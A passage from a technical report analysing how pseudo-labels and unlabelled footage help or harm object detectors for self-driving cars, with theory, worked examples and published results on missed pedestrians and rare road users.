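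The August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* comes closer to describing pseudo-labels. Waymo writes that it selects relevant data from its drives, categorises it with "advanced auto-labelers", retrains its models, and tests them in simulation and against its safety framework. The post again mentions teacher and student models as a way to save computing power in the car.

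Waymo has confirmed that it uses both distillation and automatic labelling. It does not explain in either post whether the automatic labels include object boxes, whether they use later frames or lidar, or how much confidence a label needs to be used. It also gives no figures for the share of its training footage that people have labelled, how often people check the automatic labels, or how many pedestrians and cyclists those labels miss.

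## When can unlabelled data help, and when can it make a model worse?

Unlabelled images can improve a model only if how images look is related to what the model has to predict. Pseudo-labels raised the score of Yang and colleagues' detector on drone images but didn't measurably change it on images of waste. We can't use theory to predict results like these for a given dataset, but we can use it to identify what they depend on.

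### What footage contains without labels

Let x be an image and y whether it shows a pedestrian. A labelled frame provides both x and y, while an unlabelled frame provides only x. A large pool of unlabelled footage can therefore show p(x), the distribution of images, such as how common wet streets are or which scenes resemble one another. But the model has to estimate p(y|x), the probability of a pedestrian given the image, and p(x) alone places no constraint on p(y|x).

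*Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) describes a simple case in which unlabelled images are useless. Suppose one set of parameters determines which images occur, and an independent set determines their labels. A million unlabelled images would then give a precise estimate of the first set but no information about the second. At the opposite extreme, the distribution of images, p(x), completely determines the best classifier. A learner that knows p(x) then makes no errors, while the error of a learner that uses only n labelled images shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n.

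Driving falls somewhere in between. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, start from the principle that unlabelled data can help when the label causes the features, but not when the features cause the label. A pedestrian on the road causes the pixels that show her, which is the favourable direction. The distribution of images is then a mixture:

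p(x) = p(pedestrian) p(x | pedestrian) + p(no pedestrian) p(x | no pedestrian).

A method that can separate unlabelled frames with pedestrians from those without needs only a few labels to tell which group is which. But lighting, weather and the camera usually affect the pixels far more than one pedestrian does, so the most distinct groups may have nothing to do with pedestrians.

Unlabelled footage can help a little even when p(x) carries no information about p(y|x). Mey and Loog point out that a model's expected error is an average over p(x), so it helps to know which images are common. The drawback for a safety-critical model is that this favours accuracy on ordinary scenes over unusual ones.

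### Smoothness, clusters and low density

Most methods assume some link between p(x) and p(y|x). According to *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025), proofs that unlabelled data helps with a single task usually need such an assumption, and without one a semi-supervised learner does no better than one that ignores the unlabelled data. Mey and Loog describe the common assumptions. The driving cases below are illustrations.

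The smoothness assumption is that two inputs close together probably have the same label. Consistency training relies on this assumption, which holds for a frame and a slightly darker copy because the pedestrian is still there. It can fail when the pedestrian is far away. A pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 tall covers 160 of the roughly two million pixels in a high-definition frame, so erasing her changes less than 0.01% of the image but reverses the label. The frame with her in it is closer, pixel by pixel, to the same street without her than to almost any other picture of a pedestrian.

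The cluster assumption is that inputs form groups whose members share a label. Cropped images of trams and pedestrians probably satisfy it, since their shapes differ so much that a few labels could identify both groups. Whole frames may instead group into day and night, with pedestrians in both.

The low-density assumption is that the boundary between classes lies where there are few examples. This works well for cars and pedestrians, because hardly anything on the road looks like a mix of the two. It works less well for cyclists and pedestrians, because people push bicycles, stand astride them at traffic lights and scoot along with one foot on a pedal. The true boundary therefore runs through a region with many images, and a method that moves it somewhere emptier will put some of these people in the wrong class. The assumption can also fail for rare road users. Images of wheelchair users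 are sparse because there are few wheelchair users, so a method that places the boundary in sparse regions could split them between classes. Pseudo-label training relies on this assumption, because training on a prediction as if it were certain tends to push the boundary away from the bulk of the unlabelled images.

When a strong cluster assumption holds, unlabelled data helps a lot. Mey and Loog describe results in which the gap to the best classifier shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, instead of at the usual 1/√n. But footage alone cannot confirm the assumption, because checking whether a cluster shares a label takes labels. There is also no general guarantee against harm if the assumption is wrong. Mey and Loog report that, for a broad family of classifiers, some labelling of the unlabelled points always exists under which the semi-supervised model does worse on them than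 the supervised one.

Some methods use unlabelled data to estimate the model's error, which can make the estimate less noisy without assuming that the data form clusters. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) belongs to this line of work. If engineers know what share of images contain a pedestrian, they can take the average loss over all unlabelled images, subtract the part due to images with pedestrians, and so estimate the loss on images without them. However, this share changes from road to road, and engineers would have to know it for the unlabelled footage.

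### How a wrong model gets worse with more data

Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, showed that unlabelled data can increase a model's bias when the model's assumptions are false. Bias is the part of a model's error that more data of the same kind does not remove.

Their analysis concerns generative models, which describe images and labels together as p(x, y|θ), where θ stands for the parameters. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that makes the observed data most probable. A labelled image contributes log p(x, y|θ) to that choice. An unlabelled image contributes log p(x|θ), the probability of the image summed over both possible labels. If a share λ of the images have labels, then with enough images the chosen θ tends to the one that maximises

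λ E[log p(x, y|θ)] + (1 − λ) E[log p(x|θ)],

where E is the average over all images. (This λ is a share of the data, unlike the loss weight λ in pseudo-label training.)

If the model is correct, meaning that some θ describes the world exactly, both terms reach their maximum at that θ. The mix of labelled and unlabelled data then doesn't affect where the fit ends up, and every extra image reduces the random scatter around that point. So unlabelled data always helps in this case, at least once there is plenty of data.

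If no θ is exactly right, the labelled term can reach its maximum at one value, θ_L, and the unlabelled term at another, θ_U. With labels alone, more data brings the fit closer to θ_L. As unlabelled images are added, λ falls towards zero and the fit moves towards θ_U, which describes the images best but may classify them worse. The scatter still shrinks, so the fit becomes more precise even if the model classifies worse.

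A longer draft, *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, includes an example with two measurements and two classes. The measurements are correlated in one class, but the model assumes that they are independent. Only the share of each class has to be estimated, and the true shares are 3/5 and 2/5. Counting labelled samples gives the correct shares. Training on unlabelled samples gives the wrong ones, because changing the shares partly compensates for the missing correlation. The class boundary then moves further from the best straight line, and the model misclassifies more samples.

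Cozman and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. On a set of census records, adding unlabelled records to 30 labelled ones improved a simple classifier, but as the labelled set grew towards 3,000, unlabelled records began to make it worse. Removing scatter can outweigh the added bias when there are only 30 labels, but with 3,000 there is much less scatter to remove. They also found that problems with very many features and few labels tended to benefit, and they count image recognition among these. Unbiased Teacher's gains on COCO also shrank as the share of labelled images rose from 1% to 10%, although they stayed positive.

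### Pedestrians and lighting

In a hypothetical example of the drift, a model can only sort street images into two groups. Half of the images contain a pedestrian. Half are bright and half are dim, whether or not a pedestrian is present. If the model sorts the images by pedestrian shape, it errs on 10% of them. If it sorts them by lighting, it errs on 50%, because half of the images in each group contain a pedestrian and the model gives the whole group one answer.

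Suppose lighting gives a slightly better description of the images, worth 0.1 per image in log-probability. The pedestrian grouping is better at the labels. If it is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, the right label gets an average log-probability of

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325.

The lighting grouping can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, which comes to ln 0.5 = −0.693. On every labelled image, the pedestrian grouping therefore gains 0.368 for the label. It loses 0.1 on every image, labelled or not. Its average lead is

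0.368λ − 0.1,

which is positive only if more than about 27% of the images have labels.

| Labelled images | Unlabelled images | λ | Lead of the pedestrian grouping | Error of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | +0.27 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | +0.08 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.1 | −0.06 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | +0.27 | 10% |

A thousand labelled images can offset about 2,700 unlabelled ones. With 9,000 unlabelled images, the fit follows the lighting and the model does no better than chance. If those 9,000 images had been labelled, the error would have stayed at 10%. The table treats averages as exact. In practice, a model trained on a small labelled set would start with an error somewhat above 10%, and more labels would reduce it. The jump is sudden because the example allows only two groupings. Cozman and colleagues show that the fit usually moves gradually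 as λ changes.

A model with four groups, one for each combination of lighting and pedestrian presence, would remove the conflict. Unlabelled images could then help it locate the groups, and the labels would show which groups contain pedestrians. In a real image, lighting affects millions of pixels, so its advantage could easily exceed 0.368. A two-group model of this kind would then follow the lighting even if every image were labelled.

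Detectors avoid that problem because they estimate p(y|x) directly and don't model p(x). Unlabelled images have no effect on them unless engineers add a method such as pseudo-labelling or consistency training. Cozman and colleagues conjecture that any method that benefits from unlabelled data when its assumptions are right can get worse with such data when those assumptions are wrong, but they prove this only for generative models.

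### When a student corrects its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that a student can be more accurate than the teacher that labelled its data. The proof applies to classifiers that combine pseudo-labels with consistency training, and it assumes a condition called expansion.

Two images are neighbours if slightly altering each of them can produce the same image. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set of images V contains all the neighbours of its members. Class i satisfies expansion with factor c if, for every set V that makes up no more than a share a of the class,

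P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c P_i(V), 1},

where P_i is the share of the class that a set contains. In other words, no small group of images is cut off from the rest of its class.

Suppose, for example, that the teacher mislabels 10% of the pedestrian images and c is 6. The neighbours of those images make up at least 60% of the class, so at least 50% of the class are neighbours that the teacher labelled correctly. A student that copied all the teacher's errors and gave neighbours the same answer would mislabel these images too. It would then contradict at least 50% of the pseudo-labels in the class, compared with 10% if it corrected the errors. Training that rewards both agreement with the teacher and consistency between neighbours therefore favours the correction.

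The theorem also needs separation between the classes: altering an image must change its true class for at most a small share μ of images. The teacher must be wrong on less than a third of every class, and the expansion factor must exceed 3 for sets as large as the teacher's errors in its worst class. The student that best meets the combined training objective then satisfies

student's error ≤ (2 / (c − 1)) × teacher's error + (2c / (c − 1)) × μ.

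Strictly, c is the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the teacher's error rate on its worst class. With c = 6, a teacher error of 10% and μ = 0.5%, the bound is 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%. If μ is 3%, the bound rises to 11.2%, which is above the teacher's 10% error, so it no longer guarantees any improvement.

Wei and colleagues note that stronger alterations enlarge neighbourhoods, which raises c and so lowers this bound. If no alteration connects images of night-time pedestrians to daytime ones, the night-time group's neighbourhood is no larger than the group itself, and expansion fails. Darkening the daytime images might connect the two groups. But stronger alterations can also raise the bound. If a blanked-out patch happens to cover a distant pedestrian, it turns the image into one without a pedestrian, which raises μ and therefore the bound.

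The limit of one third applies to each class separately, which could exclude many driving datasets. If a teacher is wrong on 2% of all objects but on half of the wheelchair users, the theorem gives no guarantee. A missed box isn't the same as a wrong class, but Grounding DINO's many misses on COCO suggest that we can't assume the condition holds. Even where the theorem applies, it limits only the overall error. If wheelchair users made up 1% of the images, the student could get every one of them wrong and still meet a bound of 5.2%.

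Simple bell-shaped distributions can reach c = 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class. Expansion concerns all possible images, and a training set contains too few of them, so Wei and colleagues studied more realistic pictures using BigGAN, a network that generates images. Among the generated images, they found correctly classified neighbours close to misclassified images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further from the misclassified images. This makes expansion plausible for single-object pictures, but they did not test it on street scenes.

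### How much each extra image adds

Expansion explains why a student can improve, but not how the benefit grows with the amount of unlabelled footage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) work this out in *How Does Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training?* for a very small kind of network, with one hidden layer. They train it by repeating the teacher-student loop over many rounds.

They assume that some network of the same form, with weights W*, produces every true label. Let N* be the number of labels that ordinary supervised learning would need to find W*. The analysis covers the case in which engineers have between a quarter of N* and all of it. After enough rounds, the final weights W satisfy

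‖W − W*‖ ≤ 2(1 − w)(1 + C(1 − w)/√M) ‖W₀ − W*‖.

Here W₀ is the first teacher, M is the number of unlabelled examples, C collects constants, and w is the effective weight of the labelled data in the loss. The vertical bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. Close to W*, this distance was roughly proportional to the test error in the experiments.

Extra footage shrinks only the term with √M. Ten times as much removes about two-thirds of that term, and even unlimited footage leaves the factor 2(1 − w). The number of labels limits w, which cannot exceed √(N/N*). With 64% of the labels that supervised learning would need, w is at most 0.8, so the bound never falls below 40% of the first teacher's distance from W*. With only a quarter of the labels, w is at most 0.5 and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. A separate theorem shows that the loop converges to W* itself if N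 is close enough to N*. In that case, unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed by a constant fraction.

The theorem's conditions are strict. The inputs must follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the first teacher must already be close to W*, and M must be large enough. The theorem also treats the M examples as independent, but neighbouring video frames are not independent.

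Zhang and colleagues checked the trend on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 50,000 labelled images and up to 500,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy improved by up to 7% and followed the 1/√M curve closely. But the unlabelled set contained 50,000 images selected for each class, so it matched the labelled set far better than raw driving footage would.

### When the unlabelled images come from somewhere else

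Cozman and colleagues assumed that labelled images are a random selection from the same pool as the unlabelled ones, and that the pool contains no new classes. Driving data often breaks both assumptions. SODA10M's labelled training images show only Shanghai in clear daylight, and unlabelled footage from any city may contain types of vehicle missing from the label list. *C-Score* (2026) notes that when unlabelled images come from a different distribution, the model confidence that most filters use can become an unreliable guide to whether pseudo-labels are right.

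Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a classifier that moves from a source domain S, which has labels, to a target domain T, which doesn't. For any classifier h in a given class,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + ε_joint.

The source error ε_S(h) is easy to measure on labelled images. To define the divergence d(S, T), take any two classifiers from the class and compare how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. d is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all such pairs. Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled images because the calculation uses no labels. A related check is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images, and the better it succeeds, the further apart the domains are.

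The last term is the source error plus the target error of the single classifier for which that sum is lowest. Ben-David and colleagues call it λ, but this report already uses that letter in two other senses. Calculating the term requires target labels, and no amount of unlabelled footage can replace them.

Suppose a classifier is applied to crops of the kerb in two cities, and 6% of the crops in each city show the same kind of dim, upright shape. In the labelled city these shapes are always posts. In the new city they could all be posts or all be people in dark clothes. The unlabelled crops look identical either way, so the source error and the divergence are the same in both cases. If the shapes in the new city are posts, one classifier could be right in both cities and ε_joint could be zero. If they are people, any classifier must get the shapes wrong in one city or the other, so ε_joint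 is at least 6%. A classifier trained on the labelled city would then miss all of these people, and the engineers could not tell this from the unlabelled footage.

A small number of target labels would be enough to detect the problem. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a weighted mix of target and source error, α ε_T + (1 − α) ε_S, with a few labelled target images and many labelled source images. The difference between this mixed error and the true target error is at most (1 − α)(½ d + ε_joint), so a larger α reduces the effect of both the divergence d and the unknown term ε_joint. A larger α also increases the random error from the small target sample, so the best α depends on how much labelled data each domain has and how far apart the domains are.

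For deep networks, the bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a number. A large network can tell day from night almost perfectly, which can bring ½ d close to 1, and a bound of 1 on an error rate rules out nothing. Estimating d from m unlabelled images per domain also adds

4 √((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where D is the VC dimension, the largest number of images that the class of models can label in every possible way, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With an invented but modest D of one million and ten million images from each domain, this term alone is about 7. Actual detectors do much better than that after a shift, so their success must depend on structure that the bound ignores.

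### What detectors add to the problem

All these theorems concern models that give one answer per input. A detector produces a set of boxes, and neither Wei's bound nor Zhang's covers where to place a box, how to remove duplicates or how to treat the background. Applying the expansion argument to cropped regions would still leave out some missed pedestrians, because a two-stage detector generates those regions itself. If it proposes no region for a pedestrian, there is no input whose neighbours could correct the error.

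Detectors are also trained differently. Wei and colleagues fit the student to a pseudo-label for every unlabelled image, whereas detectors usually learn only from predictions that pass a confidence threshold, and a moving-average teacher keeps changing during training. Confirmation bias can develop under these conditions, with the student becoming more confident in the teacher's mistakes. The bound also applies to the best possible solution of the training objective, which ordinary training may not find. Zhang and colleagues analyse the training process, but only for their one-layer network.

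For street footage, c and μ are also unknown, and so is ε_joint until somebody labels part of the target data. Engineers therefore have to train models with and without the unlabelled images and compare them on labelled test images from the roads where the car will drive. Cozman and colleagues suggest that if adding unlabelled data lowers performance, this should be treated as a sign that the model's assumptions are wrong. They add that a few hundred well-chosen labels may help more than thousands of unlabelled samples.

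## How do wrong pseudo-labels turn into missed objects?

If the teacher scores a cyclist below the confidence threshold, the cyclist gets no pseudo-label. The student then trains with the cyclist treated as background and becomes less likely to detect similar cyclists.

During training, a region that overlaps a target box enough takes that box's class as its target, and any other region counts as background. If the student gives a region a score p for "cyclist", the usual loss is −ln p when the target is a cyclist and −ln(1 − p) when it is background. The slope of this loss determines how hard training pushes the score, with a strength of 1 − p upward for a cyclist and p downward for background. If the student scores a real cyclist at 0.55, a correct pseudo-label would push the score up with a strength of 0.45, but if the pseudo-label is missing, training pushes the score down with a strength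 of 0.55. Because the downward push equals p, a missing pseudo-label lowers the score more strongly the closer the student is to detecting the cyclist.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a side effect of high thresholds, which keep pseudo-labels precise but turn real objects that the teacher detects with low confidence into examples of background.

### How many cyclists become background

The table compares two teachers on an invented training set with 100 labelled cyclists and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The first keeps 400 of the unlabelled cyclists as pseudo-labels, and the second keeps 800. In the last row, the loss excludes half of the 600 regions that the first teacher missed.

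| | Cyclists with a correct label | Cyclists treated as background | Left out | Wrong share of those used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher keeps 400 | 500 | 600 | 0 | 55% |
| Teacher keeps 800 | 900 | 200 | 0 | 18% |
| Teacher keeps 400, half of the misses left out | 500 | 300 | 300 | 37.5% |

If all these cyclists looked the same to the student and counted equally in the loss, the student would minimise its average loss by giving each cyclist a score equal to the share with a correct label. That share is 0.45 for the first teacher, 0.82 for the second and 0.625 for the last row. A car that uses the student trained with the first teacher and ignores scores below 0.5 would miss all of them.

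In practice, the cyclists a teacher misses are mostly the difficult ones, such as those far away or partly hidden. The student can therefore keep high scores for easy cyclists while its scores for difficult ones fall well below 0.45. Training also usually repeats the labelled frames more often than the unlabelled ones, so the 100 human labels have more influence than their number suggests.

The error can grow if the student becomes the next teacher. Suppose the data contains 10 labelled and 100 unlabelled cyclists towing trailers, and the first teacher keeps 20 of the unlabelled ones. Only 30 of the 110 then have a correct label, so by the same reasoning the student's score for such cyclists settles near 0.27. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, this student would keep none of the unlabelled ones in the next round, and the share with a correct label would fall to 10 of 110, or 9%.

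This is a form of confirmation bias, which *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) defines as a network overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, after which its outputs get worse still. This decline isn't inevitable. On the waste images, Yang and colleagues trained a small student with labels from a larger teacher, and the student scored 39.2 mAP compared with the teacher's 35.1.

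More accurate pseudo-labels don't guarantee a better student. In *De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025), Fu, Liu and colleagues repeatedly updated the pseudo-labels while adapting a detector from photographs to comics. The pseudo-labels improved markedly, but the detector scored 46.1 mAP, compared with 46.5 without the updates. Fu and colleagues found that many of the correct pseudo-labels belonged to objects on which the model already had a low loss, so the model learned little from them.

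### Misses, false objects, wrong classes and misplaced boxes

Pseudo-labels can be wrong in other ways. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) lists noisy labels, boxes around objects that don't exist and inaccurate coordinates among the faults of open-vocabulary models. A box around a shadow teaches the student to raise false alarms. If the teacher calls a cyclist a pedestrian, the student still learns that something is there, but it also learns to give similar cyclists a lower cyclist score, which can lead it to miss them. A misplaced box teaches the wrong position, and if it barely overlaps the real object, some regions that show the object will count as background, which can also lead to misses.

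*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of several kinds of error by adding them to human labels. It used 10% of the labels in KITTI and 1% of those in BDD100K, a large set of American dashcam images. This gave 600 to 700 images from each dataset. The table shows the resulting mAP, averaged over three training runs.

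| Errors added to the human labels | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 14.4 |
| 20% of boxes removed | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| 50% of boxes removed | 29.4 | 9.5 |
| One false box per image | 41.6 | 14.2 |
| Five false boxes per image | 33.3 | 13.0 |
| Small errors in size and position, in 20% of images | 39.4 | 11.8 |
| Larger errors in size and position, in 20% of images | 35.0 | 11.3 |

Sbeyti and colleagues conclude that missing labels do the most damage. That holds at the heavier level of each error, but at the lighter level misplaced boxes do more damage on both datasets. The amounts of each error also aren't comparable, since there is no natural way to equate a missing box with a false one. Removing a box both takes away a correct example and wrongly marks the object as background, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. On KITTI, Sbeyti and colleagues also changed the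 classes of random objects until about 13% were wrong, and the score fell to 35.9.

The boxes were removed at random, but a teacher's misses are concentrated on difficult and unfamiliar objects. The same number of teacher misses would therefore probably harm detection of those objects more than random removal harmed detection on average.

### How often teachers miss objects in street scenes

Sbeyti and colleagues then trained students on pseudo-labels using STAC, a method in which a fixed teacher labels the images once. They checked the pseudo-labels against human labels withheld from training. With a threshold of 0.4, the teacher missed 23% of the objects in KITTI and 64% of those in BDD100K. The student scored 1.3 points higher than its teacher on KITTI (48.5 against 47.2) but about one point lower on BDD100K (13.5 against 14.4), even though BDD100K supplied about 68,000 unlabelled images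 and KITTI about 5,300.

They also removed one type of error at a time. On KITTI, removing inaccurate boxes raised the student's score to 52.2, while removing false boxes raised it only to 49.0. On BDD100K, removing false boxes recovered 0.4 points and removing inaccurate ones recovered 0.1. Together, these two gains would make up only about half of the student's deficit, so the missed objects are the most likely cause of the rest.

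Sbeyti and colleagues couldn't test the effect of missed objects directly on BDD100K, because the teacher had missed at least one object in every image. On KITTI, they kept only the images with no misses, which cut the training set from 5,866 images to 2,668. The student's score fell to 47.5, so discarding the images with misses lowered the score more than the missed objects did.

### Which groups gain and which lose

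Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, had already found that semi-supervised learning benefits some groups much more than others. They compare three models, one trained on the few labelled examples, one trained on labelled and unlabelled examples together, and an ideal one trained with every label. The benefit ratio of a group is

(semi-supervised accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − baseline accuracy).

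A ratio of 1 means unlabelled data improved the group's accuracy as much as full labels would have, and a negative ratio means it made accuracy worse. If a group starts at 60% accuracy, reaches 75% with unlabelled data and could reach 80% with full labels, its ratio is 0.75. If another group starts at 40%, falls to 38% and could also reach 80%, its ratio is −0.05.

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with upper bounds on the error before and after adding pseudo-labels. With N_L labelled examples out of N in total, and a baseline error of e, the bound improves only if

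e × (N − N_L)/N < √(2 ln(4/δ)/N_L) − √(2 ln(4/δ)/N),

where δ is the accepted chance that a bound fails. The left side is the harm from wrong pseudo-labels, and the right side is the benefit of having more examples. For the 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cyclists, with δ = 5%, the two sides are equal at a baseline error of about 23%. The figure shouldn't be used as a cut-off for real detectors, since it compares worst-case bounds, treats all examples as independent and applies to classification. But it shows how the same method can help a group with a low initial error and harm one with a high initial error.

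The experiments used small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and texts (Yahoo! Answers, AG News and Jigsaw, which contains online comments labelled as toxic or not). On CIFAR-10, with 25 labels per class, accuracy rose steadily on cars but stayed low on dogs. When half the classes had only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell.

Zhu and colleagues compared eight groups of Jigsaw comments, defined by the race mentioned and whether the comment was toxic. They measured each group's benefit ratio, which is the share of the possible improvement it gained. With 400 unbalanced labels, the ratios ranged from −14% to 29%, and three groups lost accuracy. When both the labelled and unlabelled data were balanced, only one group had a negative ratio (−7%). With balanced data and 800 labels, all eight groups gained, with ratios from 4% to 25%.

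Sbeyti and colleagues report average precision for different road users on BDD100K, with the classes ordered from rarest to most common.

| Class | Teacher | Student | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 4.6 | 4.1 | −0.5 |
| Rider | 6.7 | 5.6 | −1.0 |
| Bicycle | 9.6 | 7.5 | −2.1 |
| Bus | 24.7 | 23.9 | −0.8 |
| Truck | 23.0 | 22.8 | −0.2 |
| Pedestrian | 17.1 | 13.6 | −3.4 |
| Traffic light | 7.8 | 9.1 | +1.3 |
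| Traffic sign | 14.7 | 15.4 | +0.7 |
| Car | 35.6 | 36.6 | +0.9 |

The three most common classes gained in score and the other six lost. Pedestrians lost the most, about a fifth of their score, although they are more common than buses or trucks. Rarity predicts the losses better than a low starting score does, because traffic lights started below pedestrians and bicycles but improved. The figures for riders and bicycles are less reliable, since human labellers often drew one "bicycle" box around both.

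On KITTI, by contrast, the two rarest classes, seated people and trams, gained 2.2 and 4.0 points, while cars gained 1.6. The KITTI teacher was far more accurate and missed a much smaller share of objects. Detection of rare road users therefore doesn't always get worse, but a weak teacher makes that more likely.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold leaves fewer real objects labelled as background but accepts more false detections. In experiments by Sbeyti and colleagues, a threshold of 0.4 worked best when 15% of KITTI or 10% of BDD100K was labelled, while 0.7 worked better at 25%. With 10% of BDD100K labelled, a threshold of 0.9 lowered performance by about three points. The researchers suggest starting from the average confidence score of correct detections on labelled validation images, which was about 0.36 for both datasets. Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar roads,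 so a threshold chosen this way may not suit footage from elsewhere.

A single threshold also applies equally to a distant cyclist and a nearby car. *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (Kong and Kim, 2025) replaces it with two small networks trained on labelled lidar scans. One combines the teacher's scores into an estimate of how well a box fits the object. The other sets the threshold for that estimate according to the object's class and distance, and training penalises it for rejecting good boxes or accepting bad ones.

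The results varied sharply by class. On KITTI, with 1% of the scans labelled (about 37), the score for cyclists was 62.9, compared with 45.7 for HSSDA, the best earlier method with automatic thresholds. The score for pedestrians fell from 51.9 to 47.0. With a different detector on 1% of the Waymo Open Dataset, Kong and Kim report these scores:

| | Labels only | HSSDA | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
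| Vehicles | 49.0 | 54.9 | 58.8 |
| Pedestrians | 41.2 | 43.9 | 30.6 |
| Cyclists | 5.8 | 17.5 | 34.8 |

The average score across the three classes rises from 32 with labels alone to 41 with the learned thresholds, but the pedestrian score falls by more than ten points. Kong and Kim attribute the drop to noisier pseudo-labels for pedestrians, and note that HSSDA has a separate selection rule for pedestrians while their own method uses the same settings for all classes. The Waymo results come from a single choice of labelled scans, but the drop is large enough that the method should not be used for pedestrians without further work.

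One of those shared settings is how much a box must overlap the real object to count as good. When Kong and Kim raised it from 0.75 to 0.80 on KITTI, the pedestrian score rose from 47.0 to 52.2 and the cyclist score fell from 67.4 to 61.5. At 0.85, the cyclist score fell to 47.6 and the pedestrian score stayed about the same. The learned thresholds still depend on a number that someone has to choose, and the best value differs between classes.

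### Weighting, exclusion and class balance

Soft labels, whether full class probabilities or confidence weights in the loss, limit the harm from false objects, but they can't help with an object that never becomes a pseudo-label, because there is no label to weight. When Kong and Kim added confidence weights to their learned thresholds on KITTI, detection performance rose 1.3 points for pedestrians and fell 2.9 points for cyclists. Fu and colleagues found that many false objects with scores of 0.3 or less built up late in training, and they reduced the influence of such boxes on how the model learns positions.

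Excluding uncertain regions addresses the background error itself. Yang and colleagues' zero-gating excludes boxes that score between 0.25 and 0.5, which correspond to the 300 regions left out in the cyclist example. But some of those regions really are background, and the student no longer learns to ignore them. Yang and colleagues also measured a small benefit that went mostly to large objects, whose score rose by 1.2 points, while the score for small objects rose by less than 0.1. Their images were of waste, so the result could differ for small pedestrians, but there is no evidence yet that exclusion keeps them from being missed.

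Engineers can also discard whole images that probably contain many misses. Sbeyti and colleagues estimate which images these are by dividing the number of boxes that score above the chosen confidence threshold by the number that score above 0.1. If ten boxes score above 0.1 but only three score above a threshold of 0.4, the ratio is 0.3, which suggests that the threshold removed real objects. Given a random image with many misses and a random image with few, the ratio correctly identified the worse one about 90% of the time, compared with 74% for the average confidence score. The ratio can't reveal objects that the teacher scored below 0.1.

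Discarding images also removes rare objects, so images with rare classes received a bonus in the selection. On BDD100K, a student trained on the better half of the pseudo-labelled images beat one trained on all of them. At best it scored about 0.5 points above its teacher.

Another approach is to put images with rare classes into every training batch, so that the student sees those classes more often. When Sbeyti and colleagues did this, the student's pedestrian score on BDD100K rose from 13.6 to 15.8, still below the teacher's 17.1. Giving these images more weight in the loss is simpler, but it lowered the student's score in all nine classes. Sbeyti and colleagues blame noisy labels, because errors in the labels also get more weight.

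They then added errors to the human labels and combined several remedies. The paper reports a total gain of up to 21%, which is the sum of the gains over nine classes, or about 2.3 points per class. The student's score for pedestrians rose from 11.5 to 13.7, but the original teacher, trained on the same faulty labels without any remedy, scored 15.0. The student was therefore still worse than that teacher at finding pedestrians, although it was better on average across the classes.

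### Checks by people

A person can judge a proposed box in about a second, but an object that the teacher missed may have no box. Someone then has to search the whole frame, which takes longer. Showing reviewers the boxes just below the threshold would recover some of the missed objects faster, but not those for which the teacher never proposed a box.

Active learning selects the frames for people to label, usually those on which the model is least certain. Sbeyti and colleagues started with 5% of KITTI and used this method to choose another 5%, which raised the number of labelled seated people from 51 to 164. The teacher scored about five mAP points higher, and the student about six, than with the same number of randomly chosen images. Choosing better frames to label helped much more than using more sophisticated uncertainty measures to filter pseudo-labels, which gave no advantage over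 plain confidence scores.

This approach needs people to annotate frames between rounds of training, and crowded or unusual frames probably take longer than average to label. It can also overlook objects that the model confidently treats as background. Adding some randomly chosen frames to the selection would help find them.

### Objects outside the label list

If the unlabelled footage shows a horse and the label list has no horse class, the teacher can only mislabel it or ignore it. Liu, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2022), using their own earlier method, Unbiased Teacher. They found that the detector often assigned unknown objects to a known class with high confidence, so the confidence threshold didn't remove these labels. Training on them made the student apply the known class more broadly, the updated teacher then mislabelled more objects,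 and the share of unknown objects assigned to a known class grew during training.

The experiment divided the 80 COCO classes into known and unknown classes and used 4,000 labelled images. The scores are mAP on the known classes.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | Labels only | Unbiased Teacher | Unbiased Teacher with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 16.0 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
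| 60 | 20 | 16.6 | 23.1 | 24.9 |

Without the filter that removes suspected unknown objects from the pseudo-labels, the gain from unlabelled images shrinks from 6.5 points with 20 unknown classes to 1.5 with 60. Part of this drop may occur because the pool contains fewer useful objects when fewer classes are known. But the filter recovers much of the lost gain, so misnamed objects must cause a large part of the drop.

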